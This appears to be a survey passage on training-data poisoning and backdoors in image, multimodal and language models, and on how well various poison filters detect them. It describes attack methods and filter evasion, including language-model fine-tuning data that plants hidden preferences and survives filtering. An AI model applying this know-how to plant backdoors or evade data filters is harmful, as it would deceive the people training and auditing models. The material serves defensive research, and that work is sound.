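The attack is much weaker when the defender trains the whole network, because the early layers change until the poison's representation is back among those of its own class, and the boundary hardly moves. In this setting, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisons, each with the target faintly overlaid, to succeed up to 60% of the time. Feature collision is therefore most dangerous when the features are fixed, but the defender can then look for the collision in those same features.

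### Gradient matching

An attacker with no restrictions could simply add the target image to the training set with the wrong label. Let g be the gradient that this example would produce. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, imitate its effect with correctly labelled images. They alter the images slightly so that the sum of their gradients points in nearly the same direction as g, which means making this cosine as large as possible:

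cos(g, Σᵢ ∇ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ))

The sum runs over the poisons. They also proved that if the gradient of the whole training loss keeps a positive cosine with g, and the training steps are small enough, every step makes the attacker's label more likely for the target. In their experiments, the average cosine stayed positive when the data contained poisons but became negative after an early phase when the data was clean.

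Only the sum of the poisons' gradients has to match g, so no single poison has to resemble the target. Suppose the 500-parameter model used to explain SEVER has 50,000 training points, with clean gradients about 22 long, and each of 500 poisons has an ordinary gradient plus a push of length 1 along g. The push gives each poison's gradient a cosine with g of about 0.045, a size that is typical for clean points by chance. When the poisons' gradients are summed, the ordinary parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 500, while the pushes add up to another 500 along g, so the sum's cosine with g is about 0.7. The poisons raise the variance along g by only 0.01, far too little for SEVER to detect when chance alone produces a variance of 1.2 in some direction.

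The attack worked on networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 1% for the feature-collision objective in the same setting. On ImageNet, it succeeded 80% of the time when the attacker altered 0.05% of the images, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. It was less reliable when the defender used a different architecture from the attacker's. In a benchmark with small changes to the images, poisons made with a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on that architecture but 8% of the time on VGG11. Using several architectures to make the poisons raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%.

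Geiping and colleagues also measured how far the poisons lay from their class centre and from the target in feature space. The distances were similar to those of clean images, and filters did little better than random guessing. But SAGE, starting from a few confirmed poisons, found nearly all the others in the tests described at the start, so the poisons still had something in common.

### Clean-label backdoors

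The hats pasted onto cats are a simple clean-label backdoor. Such attacks are usually inefficient because the model can already recognise the cat, so learning the hat helps little. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a more efficient attack, whose trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image that strengthens the model's prediction of the target class.

According to *Narcissus* (2022), the attacker needs only examples of the target class and has to alter at most 0.05% of the training data, or 25 images in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 30 to 64 times as often as earlier clean-label backdoors, even though the earlier attackers knew the entire training set. None of the defenses in the study fully removed its effect.

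The paper leaves the reason for this efficiency open. One plausible explanation is that the trigger builds on features the network uses anyway, so the network has little to learn from the poisons. That would also make the poisons hard to detect, since their losses would be low from the start and their gradients small.

### Patterns across a whole dataset

In the last family, indiscriminate attacks, the attacker adds a small pattern to every or nearly every training image and leaves the labels unchanged. If the labels are easier to predict from the patterns than from the photographs, the model learns the patterns and then fails on ordinary test images, which lack them.

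A defender can respond by stopping training early. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022), one poison was seven times less effective when training stopped at epoch 8. Early stopping worked less well against patterns that the network learned faster, because test accuracy never rose as high.

Fast learning also reveals that something is wrong with the dataset, because the training loss falls unusually quickly while accuracy on a small trusted set stays poor. But filtering doesn't help if every image is a poison, since no clean data would remain. If the attacker altered only some images, a low-loss filter might find them, but the attack would probably do little harm anyway because the model could learn enough from the others.

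### Which scores should detect which poisons

The table shows whether each score should pick out each kind of poison, and why. "Measured" means an experiment tested that kind of score on that kind of attack, but even then the explanation is partly inference.

| Score | Feature collision | Gradient matching | Clean-label backdoor | Whole-dataset pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class mean | Partly: features lie near another class (measured) | No: features are spread like clean ones (measured) | Hardly: the trigger suits the class (inferred) | No: the class mean moves too (inferred) |
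| Neighbours | Yes: neighbours have another label (measured) | Rarely: most neighbours share its label (measured) | Sometimes: images with the trigger can be isolated (measured for patches) | No: the neighbours are poisons too (inferred) |
| Gradient | Yes: the label doesn't fit the features (measured) | Partly: some effective poisons are isolated (measured) | Partly: some effective poisons are isolated (measured for one attack) | No: all gradients are affected (inferred) |
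| Early loss | High at first if features are fixed (inferred) | No: the model often fits the label easily (measured) | Unreliable: low only if the trigger is easy to learn (measured) | Low for nearly all points (speed measured, consequence inferred) |
| Learning record | Late learning if features are fixed (inferred) | Unclear: the poisons move between classes during training (inferred) | Unreliable: results vary by method and trigger (measured) | Fast learning, visible only against clean curves (inferred) |

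Feature collision is the easiest of these attacks to detect, and the Deep k-NN filter of Peri and colleagues caught nearly all such poisons. If the defender trains the whole network, the loss may differ from the table's prediction. In Li and colleagues' tests, the loss fell faster on these poisons than on clean images.

Most gradient-matching poisons escaped both Deep k-NN and EPIC, while detection of clean-label backdoors ranged from complete to almost none. A correct label therefore removes one source of evidence but doesn't guarantee that a poison will look normal, which also depends on how the attack works.

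### When a trigger is also a natural feature

The claim by Khaddaj and colleagues that every defense has to assume something about the data or the attack rests on four premises:

1. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input. "Contains a red square" and "contains cat ears" are both features, so every trigger is one too.
2. Natural features can work as triggers, as tennis balls do in ImageNet. Adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures likewise makes models more likely to predict "deer".
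3. An attacker can choose a plausible feature, such as a hat, and keep the labels correct.
4. Robust statistics can separate outliers from clean data only with some knowledge of how the clean data are distributed, and nobody has a precise description of this for natural images.

Two datasets can be identical in every pixel and label even though an attacker added the photos of cats in hats to one, while the same photos in the other came from people who like to photograph their cats in hats. A filter that uses only the data must treat both datasets the same way, so it either keeps the attacker's images or deletes the harmless ones. More computing power can't change this, but information about where the images came from or an assumption about what clean data look like could.

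Khaddaj and colleagues support the argument with examples rather than a formal impossibility proof, and they concede that their pasted hats look only somewhat realistic. The argument rules out a filter that works against every possible trigger without making assumptions, but it doesn't show that any particular attack is undetectable.

They then identify the assumptions behind existing defenses. Filters such as spectral signatures assume that poisons and clean points separate in feature space. Others assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, which isn't true of a hat. Some assume that training on the poisons doesn't help the model classify clean data, but a correctly labelled poison is still a picture of its class and may well help. Defenses with formal guarantees may assume that features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy, although real datasets also contain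 rare features that matter.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a feature when the training set contains k other examples with it. The output measures how strongly the model favours the example's label. The strength of the feature is

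s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If 500 poisons raise the average output from 0 to 5, the average strength is 0.01 per poison. A working backdoor has to raise the output a lot, so its strength must be high for at least some values of k. But a natural feature could be stronger still. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's, so there would be no reason to remove the attacker's first. That is reasonable if the aim is to remove shortcuts that anyone could exploit, but less satisfying if the aim is to find the poisons, because the filter could delete useful clean data and leave the planted backdoor in place.

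To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each example, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output on that example based on which other examples were in its training half. They searched for groups of examples that strongly raise one another's outputs, and deleted the 10% of examples that appeared most often in such groups. They proved that the best group consists of exactly the poisons if the trigger is strong enough, the linear formulas are accurate enough and the defender knows the number of poisons.

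The table shows their results on clean-label backdoors. Each figure is the percentage of test images with the trigger that the model still classified correctly, so higher is better. Undefended models were about 87% accurate on images without the trigger. In the first two rows, the attacker also distorted the images to make their content harder to learn. ISPL (inverse self-paced learning) looks for examples that don't help the model classify the rest.

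| Poisons | No defense | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted, 1.5% | 75.6 | 82.8 | 80.7 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| Distorted, 5% | 41.9 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Trigger only, 5% | 71.7 | 73.3 | 77.0 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| Trigger only, 10% | 52.1 | 56.8 | 52.3 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

Spectral signatures and ISPL did about as well as the strongest-feature method in the first three tests, so those poisons were quite detectable. The strongest-feature method was clearly better only in the last test. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by two to three percentage points.

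The method's assumption failed in one test of a dirty-label attack with 5% poison. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisons, enough for the network to learn the trigger completely. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Even when the researchers used the true set of poisons to calculate strength, the AUC was only 61%. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUC to 99%. A real defender couldn't calculate the AUC and might not notice the problem.

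### Filtering and robust learning

A defender may hope to avoid filtering altogether by training a model that resists backdoors. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved that, under certain conditions, the two problems are nearly equivalent. They assume that the defender knows a set of possible triggers, none of which changes the true class of an input. A classifier's robust loss is the share of examples that at least one of these triggers would make it misclassify. Their two main results are roughly as follows:

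- **A filter gives a robust classifier.** Suppose at most a third of the data is poisoned. If a filter keeps nearly all the clean points and some classifier has a low robust loss on what remains, the defender can learn a classifier with a low robust loss on new data.
- **A robust learner gives a filter.** Suppose a learning method achieves a low robust loss even when up to a third of the data are outliers. The defender can then use it to build a filter, though the proof covers only half as large a share of poisons.

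An informal argument makes the second result plausible. A robust classifier predicts the true class whether or not the trigger is present, so the defender can find mislabelled poisons by deleting points whose labels differ from the prediction. If a poison's label is correct, it matches the prediction and the point is kept. The theorems cover only mislabelled poisons, and Manoj and Blum treat clean-label backdoors as a separate problem.

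The theorems also require that some available classifier makes no errors on clean data, and that the defender can find the classifier with the lowest robust loss, which can be computationally infeasible. The results therefore don't provide a practical filter for deep networks, but they suggest that a defender can't expect robust training to be fundamentally easier than filtering.

In Manoj and Blum's "Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning", excess capacity is a model's ability to give arbitrary labels to unusual inputs without changing its predictions on ordinary ones. For example, a linear classifier with 784 features can store at least 734 separate backdoors if the clean data occupy only 50 dimensions. Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor attack of the kind they study is possible only if the model has excess capacity for one of the possible triggers. The number of poisoned examples needed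 to guarantee a successful attack doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, which is similar to what researchers have found in experiments on language models.

### False labels from a trusted source

The poisons in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* have labels that don't match their content, so they are not strictly clean-label. But the labels come from antivirus engines that dataset builders trust, so checking the labels against those engines would reveal no errors. An engine may base its verdict on a few bytes, while a learned malware detector uses features that summarise the whole file. A tiny change to a file can therefore reverse the engine's verdict while barely changing the detector's features.

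The researchers chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and tested eight detectors. They added 100 poisoned variants of each target, about 0.06% of the training data per target and 3.7% in total. Each filter then deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class. The table shows average attack success with labels from Microsoft Defender alone and from 13 engines combined.

| Defense | Microsoft Defender | 13 engines |
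|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 92.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% | 86.7% |
| SCAn | 92.5% | 84.3% |
| Sphere and slab | 90.4% | 86.2% |
| Deep partition aggregation | 88.9% | 86.4% |
| Beatrix | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| Loss filter | 88.5% | 82.1% |

SCAn and Beatrix look for statistical irregularities in the representations. Deep partition aggregation trains models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, rather than filtering the data.

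The study doesn't report true positive rates. In its tests without a defense, 25 variants per target gave success rates of 91% and 82%, and five gave 65% and 56%. Some of the filters could therefore have removed about three-quarters of the poisons and still left the attack almost as strong as the table shows, but a low true positive rate would produce the same figures.

The researchers recommend looking for very similar files and limiting their number or their weight in training. This makes sense because the variants of each target are nearly identical. None of the six defenses did this.

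### Text that stays poisoned after filtering

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning data whose answers look harmless. They gave a language model hidden instructions to favour a person, country or religion, had it write short answers to general questions, and removed every answer that visibly referred to the favoured subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still tended to name that subject when asked for their favourite leader, country or religion.

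A language-model judge given the method and the subject flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples. A word-frequency filter that compared the data with a clean version flagged 4.3% to 5.4%. Simpler versions of these filters flagged 7.8% and 3.6% of a clean dataset, so the detection rates may be little higher than the false-alarm rates. The same kinds of filter caught every poisoned example in some other attacks.

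The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the favoured subject after training on the defended data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. The poison classifier had trained on labelled examples of these same attacks, which a real defender wouldn't have.

| Defense | Reagan | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% deleted | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
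| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Informed judge | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
| Every answer paraphrased | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
| Poison classifier | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

Paraphrasing roughly halved the average on this model, though Draganov and colleagues describe its effect as marginal. No defense stopped all four attacks.

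In these tests, every example in the dataset was poisoned. A filter that deleted 5% of them left a dataset that was still entirely poisoned, and outlier scores had no clean majority to compare the poisons with. The attack's strength depended on the share of poisons rather than their number, so the results don't show that a few poisons could work in a large clean dataset. They are strong evidence that reading the examples may not reveal the attack, but only weak evidence about whether outlier scores would. In a version with a trigger, half of the examples were clean, and that attack also survived the informed judge and paraphrasing.

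Clean data can help an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), models that trained only on the poisoned examples learned little or nothing of the unwanted trait, but models showed it more often as more clean data was added to the same poisons. A defender who trained a model on the suspicious examples alone could therefore wrongly conclude that they were harmless. Scoring an example in isolation can't measure a poison's effect, because that effect depends on the rest of the dataset.

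### Searching for the attacked class

A defender who can't find the poisons might try to identify the attacker's target class instead. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) does this for trained image classifiers, without the training data. A backdoor should make its target class unusually easy to train towards, so the method trains a small add-on to the model for each class and measures how large a change it makes and how well that change aligns with the existing weights. With 20% dirty-label poison, the method ranked the right class first in 87% of tests.

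It failed on the Narcissus attack, where it ranked the right class first for only one of four network types on CIFAR-10. Three established detectors did no better, with one success in ten tests between them. Arazzi and Nocera then tried three more detectors that don't assume a particular type of attack:

- **The size of the smallest trigger.** They searched for a small pattern that would make the model predict each class. Every class had one that worked about 96% of the time, and the attacked class's pattern wasn't unusually small. It ranked sixth of ten on one network and ninth on another.
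- **Unusual alignment in either direction.** The attacked class often had the second or third most unusual alignment. But a clean model produced a larger outlier by chance, and using this score made the detection of dirty-label attacks much worse.
- **Consistency.** They repeated the measurement with three ways of generating test inputs. For one network, the attacked class scored −1.02, +0.74 and −0.57, so the average was close to zero.

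These results are for whole classes, so they don't show that a filter would miss the individual poisons. A filter can examine the altered images, which are in the training data but not in a finished model. When Arazzi and Nocera supplied the name of the attacked class, their repair method reduced the attack's success rate on a ResNet-18 from about 100% to 0.5% and lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

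## How the filters compare in tests

Researchers usually test a new filter on their own choice of attacks, networks and poisoning rates, so filters are hard to rank across papers. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues introduced a common benchmark for poisoning attacks because attack settings were inconsistent. Han and colleagues follow it for the targeted attacks in their SAGE study, with 20 trials per attack and a different target each time. *BackdoorBench*, by Wu and colleagues, is a larger common benchmark for backdoors. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers often compare new methods with only a few older ones, which can lead to biased or even false conclusions. They ran 12 attacks against 16 defenses at five poisoning rates, on four networks and four datasets, for a total of 11,492 pairings. They also tracked how fast models learn the poisons, which provided the earlier evidence on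 poisoning rate and trigger strength.

Many of the 27 defenses in the *BackdoorBench* collection repair a finished model instead of filtering its training data. Recent comparisons often come from papers that propose a new filter. RPP, SCR and TraceGuard each have the highest average true positive rate in its own paper.

### Ten backdoors on CIFAR-10

Lin and colleagues compared RPP, their filter based on how stable predictions are under noise, with twelve other methods. They ran those methods with the recommended settings, using official code where they could. The table covers RPP and five of the other methods on CIFAR-10 with classes of equal size, where every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time without a defense. One of these methods, ASSET, uses optimisation to separate clean and poisoned examples, then picks the most suspicious examples from each small batch. ISSBA is an attack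 that hides a different faint pattern in each image. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate, in percent.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Confusion training | ASSET | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.1 / 5.6 | 97.8 / 2.8 | 86.4 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 8.7 | 89.9 / 17.8 | 98.5 / 5.9 |
| Blend | 91.8 / 4.9 | 96.4 / 5.7 | 90.2 / 10.3 | 95.2 / 6.3 | 83.1 / 16.0 | 98.8 / 6.1 |
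| Trojan | 60.2 / 10.7 | 73.6 / 16.0 | 85.0 / 4.8 | 88.9 / 5.0 | 90.4 / 18.3 | 92.3 / 9.6 |
| SIG | 61.0 / 20.1 | 78.9 / 10.4 | 85.1 / 8.3 | 92.0 / 19.6 | 86.7 / 20.0 | 98.5 / 3.2 |
| ISSBA | 45.5 / 4.2 | 51.2 / 7.0 | 52.8 / 3.5 | 95.2 / 11.0 | 91.2 / 8.8 | 94.6 / 7.7 |
| WaNet | 59.6 / 8.8 | 23.1 / 10.6 | 78.6 / 8.2 | 92.6 / 9.5 | 93.0 / 11.7 | 93.7 / 6.5 |
| Sleeper Agent | 61.3 / 5.1 | 45.6 / 17.9 | 20.3 / 1.7 | 82.1 / 11.2 | 52.9 / 15.4 | 95.0 / 16.2 |
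| Adaptive patch | 85.9 / 6.7 | 91.7 / 6.6 | 55.8 / 3.6 | 84.0 / 4.3 | 55.7 / 21.3 | 92.2 / 6.0 |
| Adaptive Blend | 83.6 / 8.2 | 88.0 / 9.3 | 50.2 / 3.9 | 86.7 / 6.5 | 80.3 / 10.6 | 89.0 / 10.4 |
| Narcissus | 12.1 / 8.5 | 9.3 / 26.7 | 1.8 / 2.8 | 22.1 / 17.5 | 92.1 / 4.3 | 96.1 / 19.6 |

All six filters caught most of the BadNets and Blend poisons, so testing only those two attacks would greatly understate how much the filters differ. On Narcissus, whose trigger builds on features the network already uses, ASSET caught 92% of the poisons with its lowest false positive rate for any attack, while four of the other five filters caught less than a quarter. Activation clustering removed 9% of the Narcissus poisons and 27% of the clean images, so filtering raised the poisoning rate. However, ASSET missed almost half of the Sleeper Agent and adaptive patch poisons.

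The filters deleted different amounts of data, which makes their true positive rates harder to compare. On ISSBA, ASSET caught twice as many poisons as spectral signatures but also deleted twice as many clean images. Spectral signatures might have caught more poisons with a looser cut-off. A fairer test would compare the filters at the same false positive rate.

RPP's lead is smaller than it appears in the table, which leaves out two methods that performed nearly as well, TED and IBD-PSC. On average across the ten attacks, RPP caught 95% of the poisoned images and deleted 9% of the clean ones, while TED and IBD-PSC each caught 91% and deleted 10%. TED follows how an example's activations change from layer to layer, and IBD-PSC checks whether a prediction stays the same when the defender scales up some of the model's parameters. If 1% of the data were poisoned, only about one in ten of the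 images RPP deleted would be poisoned.

Lin and colleagues proved that RPP should delete at most about 6% of the clean points at these settings, but on average it deleted more. The proof assumes that the verified images used to set the threshold are interchangeable with the clean training images. But the preliminary model trained on the clean training images and not on the verified ones. Predictions are usually more stable on images a model has trained on, so more of the clean training images would fall below the threshold.

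### Unequal classes

Most tests use datasets with classes of equal size, which are rare in practice. Lin and colleagues shrank nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and had the attacker relabel images from the small classes as the large one. The table gives the percentage of BadNets poisons each filter caught at different ratios of largest to smallest class size.

| Filter | 1:1 | 2:1 | 10:1 | 100:1 | 200:1 |
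|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1 | 55.6 | 35.2 | 29.7 | 0.1 |
| Activation clustering | 97.8 | 56.1 | 50.8 | 39.2 | 0.0 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 86.4 | 23.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Confusion training | 93.9 | 75.1 | 68.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ASSET | 89.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RPP | 98.5 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 83.3 |

Even a 2:1 class imbalance greatly weakened the other five filters. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the filters' reliance on statistics of a class or of the whole dataset. Confusion training, for example, flags examples whose labels the model can still predict after it has lost the clean patterns. When one class dominates, the model predicts that class by default, so clean images of the class look suspicious too. RPP scores each image separately, but it also got worse on most of the ten attacks, and its average true positive rate across all ten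 fell from 95% at 1:1 to 59% at 200:1.

Imbalance may not explain the whole decline. At 200:1 the dataset has only 5,225 images, so a 1% poisoning rate means 52 poisoned images instead of 500, and many filters do worse with fewer poisons. The researchers also kept the recommended settings for each rival filter, which its designers had probably chosen for balanced data. A test with a small balanced dataset would help separate these effects.

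### SCR and eight rivals

SCR, the filter by Yang and colleagues, needs verified clean images from every class. It trains a network on the suspect data and then works as follows:

1. Approximate each example's representation h with a weighted average of the representations of verified images from the same class. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.
2. Subtract the approximation from h. The remainder, r, is the part that the clean images can't explain.
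3. In each class, estimate the direction u and the size of any shift that a group of remainders has in common. Flag classes whose shift is far larger than the median over all classes.
4. In the flagged classes, score each example by r · u, with u scaled to length 1, and delete those that score higher than verified images plausibly would.

SCR combines two earlier ideas, comparing examples with clean data and looking for a shared direction, and both mattered. When Yang and colleagues used the class mean in step 1 instead of a separate approximation for each example, the average true positive rate on Tiny ImageNet fell from 99.8% to 44.4%. When they scored examples by the length of r instead of its direction, it fell to 25.5%. Without the class check in step 3, SCR deleted about half or more of the clean data on all three datasets.

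They tested twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The table gives average true and false positive rates in percent, and the last column shows each filter's lowest true positive rate in any test.

| Filter | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 74.1 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 2.5 | 53.0 / 4.1 | 0.0 |
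| SCAn | 40.0 / 0.0 | 65.9 / 0.0 | 65.7 / 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Beatrix | 81.2 / 3.9 | 37.4 / 3.7 | 53.7 / 10.6 | 0.0 |
| FLARE | 41.3 / 10.3 | 52.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 0.3 | 0.0 |
| AGPD | 71.2 / 4.1 | 43.3 / 0.2 | 63.9 / 15.8 | 0.0 |
| Confusion training | 80.3 / 2.8 | 62.0 / 1.3 | 87.0 / 1.2 | 0.0 |
| SPECTRE | 86.0 / 3.1 | 65.6 / 0.6 | 66.1 / 0.3 | 17.2 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2 / 5.0 | 68.8 / 5.1 | 77.8 / 5.0 | 17.6 |
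| SCR | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 | 98.2 |

Six of the eight competing filters missed every poison in at least one test. They use quite different evidence. PSBD measures how predictions shift when the defender randomly switches off parts of the network, FLARE combines activations from many layers, and AGPD uses the gradients of the activations. In each test, SCAn found either at least 90% of the poisons or none, because it first has to identify the attacked class.

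These results are impressive, but the tests suited SCR in two ways. First, each attack had a single target class. If an attacker targeted most classes, the median class would also shift a lot, and no class might stand out. Second, Yang and colleagues left out attacks that succeeded 80% of the time or less. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, this removed three of the four attacks with correct labels. Lin and colleagues kept only attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time. A filter that uses a trained network's features or predictions works best when the network has learned the trigger well, so both cutoffs exclude some of the harder cases.

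### Images with text

For their TraceGuard study, Li and colleagues set up 19 attacks on models that learn from images and text. The filters had to work before any training on the suspect data. TraceGuard uses public, pretrained networks to represent each image and each text, then compares examples across the dataset. One of its six features averages the similarity between an example's text and the texts of the ten nearest images:

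S(i) = (1/10) Σⱼ tᵢ · tⱼ

Here tᵢ is the text representation, scaled to length 1, and j runs over the ten neighbours. If a picture of a dog has a caption about a boat, its neighbours' captions will mostly be about dogs, so S will be low. Other features detect phrases that recur across the dataset and phrases whose removal makes a caption fit its neighbours better. TraceGuard uses these features to rank the examples in five ways and looks for those near the top of several rankings.

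The table gives the true positive rate for six of the attacks, in percent, followed by averages over all 19. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its text, and VDC uses pretrained models to look for contradictions between the two.

| Attack | CLIPScore | VDC | Detect-CLIP | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch trigger | 97.4 | 98.4 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
| C² Attack | 1.1 | 18.3 | 4.4 | 99.6 |
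| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1 | 74.7 | 4.0 | 100.0 |
| Shadowcast | 0.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| VL-Trojan | 96.6 | 86.2 | 8.6 | 100.0 |
| CBV | 7.6 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 90.0 |
| Average true positive rate | 36.5 | 46.9 | 7.4 | 98.4 |
| Average false positive rate | 4.6 | 23.0 | 3.8 | 5.4 |

CLIPScore detects poisons whose text contradicts their image, but it fails when the attacker keeps the pair plausible. Loss filters have a similar limitation because they depend on the poisons having wrong labels. TraceGuard did well against both contradictory and plausible pairs because it also uses patterns that many poisons share.

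TraceGuard's performance depends on the poisoning rate. The 19 attacks used the rates from their original papers. When Li and colleagues lowered the rate for one of them, BadCLIP++, TraceGuard missed the poisons at all four rates they tried below 5%. They also report that 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time after filtering, but one of these, CorruptEncoder, had succeeded only 0.02% of the time without a defense.

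### Conflicting results

Two studies can get very different results from the same filter on the same kind of attack. Confusion training caught 87% of the adaptive Blend poisons on CIFAR-10 in Lin and colleagues' test and none in Yang and colleagues' test. On BadNets, it caught 94% and 95%, respectively. The number of verified clean images may partly explain the difference on adaptive Blend. Yang and colleagues gave confusion training 300 on CIFAR-10, whereas its designers used 2,000 in their main tests and got less consistent results with 250. The two studies also used different networks, and confusion training is sensitive to the choice of network.

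Activation clustering caught only 9% of the Narcissus poisons in Lin and colleagues' test. In Han and colleagues' test, it cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 4%, so it probably caught a larger share of the poisons there. Han and colleagues poisoned 500 images, or 10% of the target class. If Lin and colleagues used a different number of poisons or a different trigger, the clusters could have formed differently.

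Detect-CLIP appears to be the neighbour-distance filter that separated patch triggers from clean image-caption pairs almost perfectly in its designers' tests. In Li and colleagues' test, it caught 4.8% of the patch poisons and deleted 5% of the clean pairs, which is no better than random deletion. The designers used features from a CLIP model trained on the poisoned data. If Li and colleagues used a public model that had not been trained on the trigger, the poisons would probably not have looked isolated. Their result would then show that the filter needs features from a model trained on the suspect data, rather than that it fails on patch triggers.

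Researchers also give some filters information that a defender wouldn't have, as Yang and colleagues did with SPECTRE. This advantage makes SPECTRE's failures in their tests more informative than its successes. Even with the extra information, it caught only 66% of the poisons on average on CIFAR-100.

A comparison can also use a method for a task it wasn't designed for. Meta-Sift caught few poisons in Han and colleagues' test of gradient matching, but it was designed to find a small set of examples that are almost certainly clean. Han and colleagues reversed its ranking and deleted the 1,000 examples ranked least likely to be clean, and a method that is good at finding clean examples may not be good at ranking suspicious ones.

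### Attack success and lost accuracy

Han and colleagues also tested four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, each using 500 poisoned images with correct labels. They trained the same type of network with the same settings after each filter and averaged the results over ten runs. Three of the attacks, called Wicked, use familiar triggers on carefully chosen images. The table gives attack success rates, with the range of accuracy on ordinary images in the last row.

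| Attack | No defense | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% | 81% | 7% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% | 57% | 10% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% | 76% | 7% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 93–95% | 90–95% | 90–94% | 91–95% | 46–55% |

FLARE lowered attack success the most, but the models trained after it misclassified about half of the ordinary images, so few defenders could use them. Among the filters that preserved accuracy, SAGE did best on the Wicked attacks, but it still left a serious problem because the backdoors worked 27% to 46% of the time.

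Deleting data can also weaken an attack by chance, so studies need to compare filters with random deletion. Yang and colleagues randomly deleted as many images from each class as SCR had removed. Attacks still succeeded 94% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 60% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with less than 1% after SCR. Li and colleagues ran a similar test with the BadCLIP++ attack, which succeeded more than 87% of the time after random deletion and 4% after TraceGuard. In both studies, the benefit came from which examples the filter removed.

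### Attackers who know the filter

Most of these tests use attacks designed to evade other defenses, or no defense at all. Lin and colleagues tested RPP against two attackers who know how it works. One uses a fainter trigger and raises the poisoning rate to 10% to compensate. The other adds noise to a fifth of the poisons and labels them correctly, to make the model's predictions less stable. On balanced data, RPP caught 99.7% of the poisons in the first attack and 90% in the second, but these rates fell to 47% and 60% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. Both attacks follow a fixed recipe, whereas Koh and colleagues had searched for the most damaging poisons that would pass a filter, and a similar search could do better against RPP.

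Li and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of TraceGuard. In one test using BadCLIP++'s setup, the attacker adjusted both images and wording, and TraceGuard caught only 1% of the poisoned examples. But the changes also reduced the attack's success rate without a defense from 87% to 8%. Studies of evasion should therefore always report how well the modified attack works without a filter. The result for Text-Guided Backdoor was more worrying, because alternating between two phrasings cut TraceGuard's true positive rate from 100% to 13% and raised attack success after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

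### Mistakes in the trusted set

RPP, SCR, SAGE and confusion training all compare the suspect data with clean examples that the defender is assumed to have verified. RPP needed 100 of these images, while SCR used 30 per class, or 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

Han and colleagues warn that such defenses fail even when less than 1% of the trusted set is poisoned. They base this on *META-SIFT*, in which Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) deliberately contaminated the trusted sets of five defenses. The last column gives the result of guessing or of using no defense.

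| Defense and measure | Poisons in trusted set | Clean set | Contaminated set | Guessing or no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, true positive rate | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.1% | 50% |
| MNTD, AUC | 10 of 1,000 | 99.9% | 62.8% | 50% |
| I-BAU, attack success | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| Neural Cleanse, attack success | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net, accuracy | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% |

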